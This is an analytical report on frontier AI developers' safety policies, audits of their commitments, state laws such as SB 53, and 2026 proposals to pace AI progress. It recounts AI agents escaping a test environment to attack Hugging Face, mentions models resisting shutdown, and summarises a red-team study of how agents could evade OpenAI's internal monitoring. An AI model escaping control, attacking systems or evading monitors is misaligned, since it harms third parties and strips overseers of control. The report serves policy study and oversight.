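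Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February and September 2025, and April 2026. Its premise is much like Anthropic's. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the company acknowledges its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. For example, if two companies have equally dangerous models and only one guards its model well, a thief will go to the other, so the careful company protects its property but hardly makes the world safer.

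Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly expanded its commitments, even though this reasoning could be used to argue for doing less until others do more. In September 2025 it added the risks of people using models to manipulate others on a large scale and of models resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI had relaxed its testing for a closely related risk five months earlier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, welcomes a stricter security level and new capability levels to track, but calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

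### Necessity, reciprocity and unworkable rules

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in 2026 because the policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate in the United States was hostile to regulation, and no company could build the strongest safeguards alone.

The evidence on biological risk was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. The threshold for automated research is no easier to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and calculated from its figures that AI progress had sped up by a factor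 of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2.

A rule with such an unclear boundary is hard to apply, as navies found with "merchant vessel". But the ambiguity does not explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, since by its own account it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could not, however, persuade governments and other companies to act on evidence that did not fully convince Anthropic itself.

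Anthropic's complaint about politics is closer to an argument about reciprocity. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, and a law would have bound its rivals as well. Without one, each company's restraint depends on what it expects the others to do.

On safeguards, Anthropic mainly argues that the rule was unworkable. It cites RAND, an American research institute, which judged that its highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. But a company that cannot build a safeguard can still pause, as the old policy required. The Nuremberg judges likewise held that a submarine commander who could not rescue a ship's crew should let the ship go.

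Anthropic therefore needed a further reason to continue, and it gave one in the introduction to the new policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This necessity claim is unusual because the loss Anthropic wants to avoid is partly the public's. But continuing also suits the company, and outsiders cannot easily separate the public's interest from Anthropic's.

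Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Strict reciprocity would have required a breach by a rival, and Anthropic was not responding to a particular one. Fear of future rivals fits the evidence better. The German navy also drafted its order on armed merchant ships before the British conduct it later cited, but it did so in secret, whereas Anthropic published its reasoning.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that costly safeguards, or the prospect of a pause, gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. A company that expects to be able to continue can describe the danger more frankly. This is a fair point about badly designed rules, but it also amounts to admitting that the company might have played down its own findings.

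All these documents were written for the public and deserve the same caution as diplomatic notes. The prospectus, however, was written for investors. Mowshowitz reads it as a statement that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Because a company can be sued for misleading investors, the prospectus is somewhat better evidence of how Anthropic sees the competition. But lawyers also list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning about rivals may overstate what the managers believe.

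### An honest revision or a broken promise

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, doing so would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause would also have been a believable signal that the danger was serious, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies going ahead would have much less effect.

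They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety, or board approval before releasing very capable models. They argued that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for regulation.

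Some readers felt deceived. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted the day it was announced, anticipated this reaction. According to the post, Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had expressly reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct that impression. Anthropic had benefited from a promise that sounded firmer than it was, so having reserved the right to change it is only a partial defence.

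The better defence is that an honest revision does less harm than a promise the company would have broken. Williams and Freund set out three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in its place. They prefer the third option, and had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

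That judgement may be right, but nobody can check it, because Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the levels at which it expected compliance to become impossible. Revising a promise before breaking it also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. The Nuremberg tribunal could find that Dönitz had violated the Protocol because its text had not changed since 1936. If Anthropic now releases a model that its old policy would have blocked, it will not have broken its current policy. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can still check a release against them.

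The open revision is clearly better than the German navy's unannounced exceptions of 1939 for readers trying to understand the danger, but the difference is smaller for people who relied on the restraint.

Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next frontier model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking and might wait longer. Version 3.0 of the company's policy had removed references to cyber operations, so its list of thresholds no longer mentioned the danger that prompted the delay.

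Accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one. Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary, a month after Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. A six-week delay at a time the company chose is still a much smaller sacrifice than stopping until the safeguards are ready, however long that takes.

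### How companies differ from countries at war

AI developers are not at war, so they should find it harder than a government facing defeat to claim that necessity justifies abandoning a restraint. They partly get around this by appealing to the necessity that states face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against stopping altogether, partly on the grounds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

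AI companies also depend on employees who can choose to work elsewhere, whereas navies did not have to treat merchant sailors well to recruit crews. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. After a few had done so, those companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect.

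Amodei has a stake in this account, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to be hired. A more basic objection is that a company that races to set a good example still encourages others to race. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the example it sets justifies that encouragement.

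Investors could in principle punish restraint, but Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the November delay. One morning's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but it suggests that restraint may benefit an AI developer, whereas a submarine never benefited from firing a warning shot.

Governments in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of the Californian law and the European code of practice. These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its framework entirely, but they let the company decide much of what it contains. People harmed by a model may also be able to sue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN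 #86*, report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of their systems, and Amodei has argued that complying with a new federal law should not shield companies from liability.

These differences weaken the analogy less than they seem to, because outsiders mattered at sea too. American threats restrained German submarines until Germany's leaders decided they could win before American forces arrived. Customers, courts and regulators could likewise restrain AI developers, but might fail if a company came to think it was close to a decisive lead.

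A more serious problem for the comparison is that developers can change their rules on their own, whereas Germany could not amend the Protocol by itself. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No rival, government or customer has to agree. The company need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect, and can therefore give less notice than the one day Germany gave of unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917.

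A closer historical parallel may be the treaty revision of 1930, when the naval powers dropped the stricter parts of the Washington text although no war had forced them to. They probably wanted a text that every navy would accept, much as Anthropic wanted what it called "more realistic unilateral commitments". Far more states signed the weaker text than the stronger one, but it still failed in 1939.

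### Safeguards that spread

Developers have also copied one another's safeguards, so competition does not only erode restraints. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since built biological-weapons filters like the ones it developed for ASL-3. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

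Imitation is only part of the explanation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise such frameworks, and the new laws have added to the pressure. A list of policies also shows little about how demanding they are. The biological filters are better evidence, because companies have to build and run them and the filters sometimes block legitimate users.

Anthropic wrote that it had put its current safeguards, the ASL-3 protections, in place alone and "at reasonable costs", and it has kept strengthening its tests of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological filters. Its aim was to match the combined efforts of all the outside participants in its reward scheme. So far, the restraints that developers have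 kept and copied are mostly ones that put them at little disadvantage against their rivals. Anthropic turned its more burdensome commitments into recommendations before it had to meet them.

Williams and Freund feared that other developers would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments, but there have been only a few months in which to check. Google DeepMind tightened its security standard less than two months after Anthropic's version 3.0, and OpenAI reaffirmed its existing framework in May. Neither seems to have weakened its policy in response to Anthropic's change during that time, although OpenAI already had a competitor clause and did not need to add one.

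## Audits of AI commitments and what followed breaches

Researchers test whether AI developers keep their promises by comparing the text of each promise with the company's conduct, but most of what they know about that conduct comes from the companies themselves. The earliest promises they can test this way are the ones that companies made to governments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

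### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to protect model weights (the files a thief would need to copy a model), and to report publicly on what their models could do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

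In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence up to the end of 2024 that the 16 companies had met each indicator, counting only material that the company itself had published. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent, with an average of 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

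The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies together earned about 8 of a possible 48 points.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has a reason to keep the details from thieves. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one may have had very few obligations. High scores may overstate compliance, because the researchers set aside leaks, journalism and outside analysis, leaving no evidence that could contradict a company's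 own account.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made more specific promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

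The promise to publish is much easier to audit, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept the Seoul promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. That majority includes both companies that published an incomplete framework and companies that published none. METR later counted twenty signatories, after four more companies had joined, and twelve published policies.

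xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date as well, and published one in August 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, now includes it. The delay brought xAI some bad publicity and no other visible cost.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a short report on the model's safety about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul summit commitments by publishing the report late. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments. The British and South Korean governments, which had hosted the summit, imposed no penalty, and the commitments had not provided for one.

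### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of these audits is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, applying fixed standards but deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades.

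| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

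The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer, or perhaps their answers gave the reviewers more evidence to credit. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Some indicators also reward cooperation with the institute, since one records whether a company answered the survey and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

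A low grade in the index is weaker evidence of a broken promise than a low score in the White House study, because the index's reviewers were judging safety, and a company can keep all its promises and still be unsafe. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so they cannot have broken them. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments. In the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the index's reviewers were still urging both companies to publish a full framework.

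The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The reviewers included Google DeepMind even though most of its revisions had added commitments.

### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty for large developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, explains that the law requires a company to follow whatever framework it writes, but does not specify what standards the framework must contain. The framework must cover models used only by employees as well as those released to the public. The law also prohibits companies from making misleading statements about their compliance. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by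 Public.Law, limits the penalty to $1 million per violation and allows only the state's attorney general to sue. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest takes in more than $1 million a day.

A developer can still escape a commitment under SB 53 by amending its framework first. It then has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could apparently loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. But it cannot use a later amendment to excuse an earlier breach, and the public justification is more than the White House or Seoul commitments required.

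New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, follows the same model. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent threat, and it sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

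The European Union comes closer to setting the content. Its code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. Signatories must assess the risks the code names and send any change in their framework to the European regulator within five working days. They still set many of their own thresholds, but they cannot remove a whole category of risk by amending their framework. The European Commission can fine a signatory up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It has had that power over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use it.

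Breaches of California's SB 53 may go undetected. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an American advocacy group, objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, is more hopeful. It describes a system in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it, but it accepts that California still has to build much of the capacity to do so. Of the two best-known complaints in the law's first year, one began with a watchdog group and the other with the victim of an attack.

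### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report released with it, described the model as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

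OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company admitted the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

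OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend than its reading of the text. It applied the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that safeguards were unnecessary. The cautious course would have been to assume the model had both capabilities.

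The dispute resembles the one over "merchant vessel", except that OpenAI wrote the rule that bound it. OpenAI did not need to amend its framework, because it explained what the framework meant in the report on the model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had announced no case over the release. Without a ruling, other developers do not know whether they can interpret an ambiguous rule in their own favour after a release.

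### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

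SB 53 did not apply to the attack. The law was meant for catastrophes that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and the state said the attack did not meet its threshold for reporting. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, notes that Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Scott Wiener, the legislator behind SB 53, who called the choice of a narrower law a mistake. OpenAI disclosed the attack though no rule required it to.

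In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal covered only incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which would probably have included the Hugging Face attack. It would also bind OpenAI's rivals, two of which, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed similar breakouts within days.

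Officials were stricter than the statute. Fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

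The complaint relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53, which its title page does not cite. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it, because the company had given assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. A voluntary assurance can therefore create legal risk if the public relies on it and it proves false. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

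The court has not yet ruled, so the consequences of the attack for OpenAI are unknown. If the court considers a penalty, the company could point to its rivals' breakouts, much as Allied practice helped Dönitz at sentencing. But California is seeking an injunction as well as money, and the court could order better safeguards no matter how common such failures were.

Bonta also had leverage over OpenAI because he had approved its restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement. The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model. This account comes from *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. If it is right, OpenAI cannot change those commitments on its own, though it can change its framework. Few companies will need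 such a major approval from a regulator, so this method would be hard to repeat.

### Evaluators inside the companies

No one could have learned from the public scorecards that OpenAI's test environment was leaking. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators see more. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot stop METR from publishing a report. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

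OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish under their own names, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may matter more than a redaction if it holds back a warning until after a model's release.

In an earlier test with such access, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents as of 21 July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring any runs of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Public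 documents did not mention this gap, so an audit limited to them would have missed it. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change. METR can describe a problem but cannot stop a release, and it gets access only if the developer agrees.

### Have unpunished breaches become the standard?

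The complaints about xAI, Google and GPT-5.3-Codex brought no known penalty, but companies do not seem to have concluded that they could ignore their promises to publish. xAI eventually published its framework, and the Future of Life Institute found that five American developers issued fuller ones as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The timing suggests that the law was pushing companies to publish, although they were also competing for customers and staff who cared about safety.

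Meanwhile, the same developers were weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. That description fits the pause pledges, but tolerance of breaches is a poor explanation for their erosion. The companies mostly changed the pledges before they had to keep them, so there was usually no breach to tolerate.

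SB 53 itself may have encouraged some of the retreat, because bold promises carry legal risk once a court can enforce a company's framework. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing is only suggestive, since OpenAI had added its competitor clause in April 2025, five months before California passed the law, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its change.

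So far the law has strengthened developers' duty to have a framework and follow it, while leaving them free to promise less. Voluntary commitments also continue. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that in October companies were starting to adopt a new self-regulatory framework from President Trump as state and federal investigations of them multiplied.

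California may soon have better evidence of how often AI safety incidents occur. From January 2027, state officials must publish yearly summaries of developers' incident reports and whistleblower reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But the summaries will be anonymous, so readers will not be able to match an incident to the company whose framework should have prevented it.

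## Offers of mutual restraint among AI developers in 2026

A competitor clause lets a developer do less on safety if its rivals do less. During 2026, leaders and employees of the same companies began to discuss the opposite bargain, in which each company would slow down if the others did. They did so in public, so their offers can be compared with what they have done since.

### The July statement

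*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers, warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world control the speed of "automated AI development" across all the leading companies.

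The signatories asked for the means to slow down, in case the world needed them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to do so themselves. They explained that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

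### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. By "pacing" he meant that developers should take long enough to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should halt training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

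His rivals replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs the former xAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Neither Musk nor Hassabis committed to any action in the posts Berkowitz quotes.

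Amodei and Altman were more specific. The table draws on Amodei's essay and on Altman's statements in Berkowitz's article and in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

| | Would do alone | Would do only with rivals | Left to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| July signatories | No promise | No promise | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing |
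| Amodei | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Require evaluators at other companies, help with legal obstacles to coordination, and negotiate with China |
| Altman | Admit evaluators too, work on safety without waiting for a law, and postpone OpenAI's stock market listing | Pace the frontier, on terms he did not specify | Set a federal framework of safety standards |

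No developer promised to slow down alone. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any rival had agreed to follow, but evaluators burden a developer much less than a delay does. Amodei's second and third steps resemble the American proposal of 1915, in which each side would give up its most damaging methods only if the other did. However, the United States was neutral when it made that proposal, while the 2026 terms came from a competitor.

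Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is shorter than the year or two he hoped to gain, an agreement among American companies would not be enough, and his plan would depend on its hardest step, an agreement with China.

He ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compared this limit to Cold War limits on missile numbers. His argument holds if both sides slow down by similar amounts, but a country that slowed alone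 would lose much more. Inspectors can also count missiles more easily than they can measure research.

### Trump, China and the profit motive

President Trump rejected a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China on AI, that he wanted to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. His position was a serious obstacle because both the July signatories and Amodei had left the hardest parts to the American government.

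The Chinese government also criticized the appeals, calling them fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that such confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had made this reply easy by writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and that the United States should maintain its controls on chip exports while it negotiated. China could reasonably read this as a request to stay behind in AI. But the reply was a competitor's public statement, so it reveals little about what China might accept in private. Later in September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

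Other critics doubted the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is meant to reassure companies that might otherwise refuse, but it also means the leading company could keep its lead.

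Political timing may also have mattered. The essay appeared less than eight weeks before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that public restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Slowing down would still be expensive. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, said the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma and thought investors would push them to keep going. AI shares fell in the week after the essay. OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing, which Altman attributed to the amount of safety work it had to do, was therefore better evidence of concern than any of the posts, though not conclusive, because a company may have several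 reasons to delay a share sale.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A court might treat an agreement to delay better models like an agreement to produce less steel, even if the companies' purpose was safety. Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

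*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. Altman had already said that OpenAI needed neither an exemption nor a new law to start addressing safety. Both positions are plausible for measures such as sharing test methods or admitting evaluators, which don't reduce competition much. They are harder to defend for a joint limit on model capability, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would slow developers down.

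The government's main response did not solve this problem. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies had asked for help slowing down, but the accord left them to check themselves while they continued at full speed.

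### Why training compute is a poor measure

Any agreement on the pace of AI development must limit some quantity, and each company must have a good enough chance of detecting a rival's breach to deter cheating. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is an obvious candidate because it requires chips and electricity that are hard to hide.

A fixed limit on training compute restrains developers less over time, because they keep learning to do more with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer that stayed under the limit could, after one year, train a model that would have needed six times as much compute when the limit was set, and after two years, 36 times as much.

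In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high, so outsiders could not have used such estimates to police a compute limit. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. It is a better guide to how fast a company can make discoveries than to how capable its next model will be.

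A limit on training would also miss improvements that come later. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of training were becoming less effective as companies turned to models that reason at length when answering a question. This reasoning takes compute each time someone uses the model, rather than during training.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

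On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Its developer then tests it on text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss

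Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Better models have lower loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

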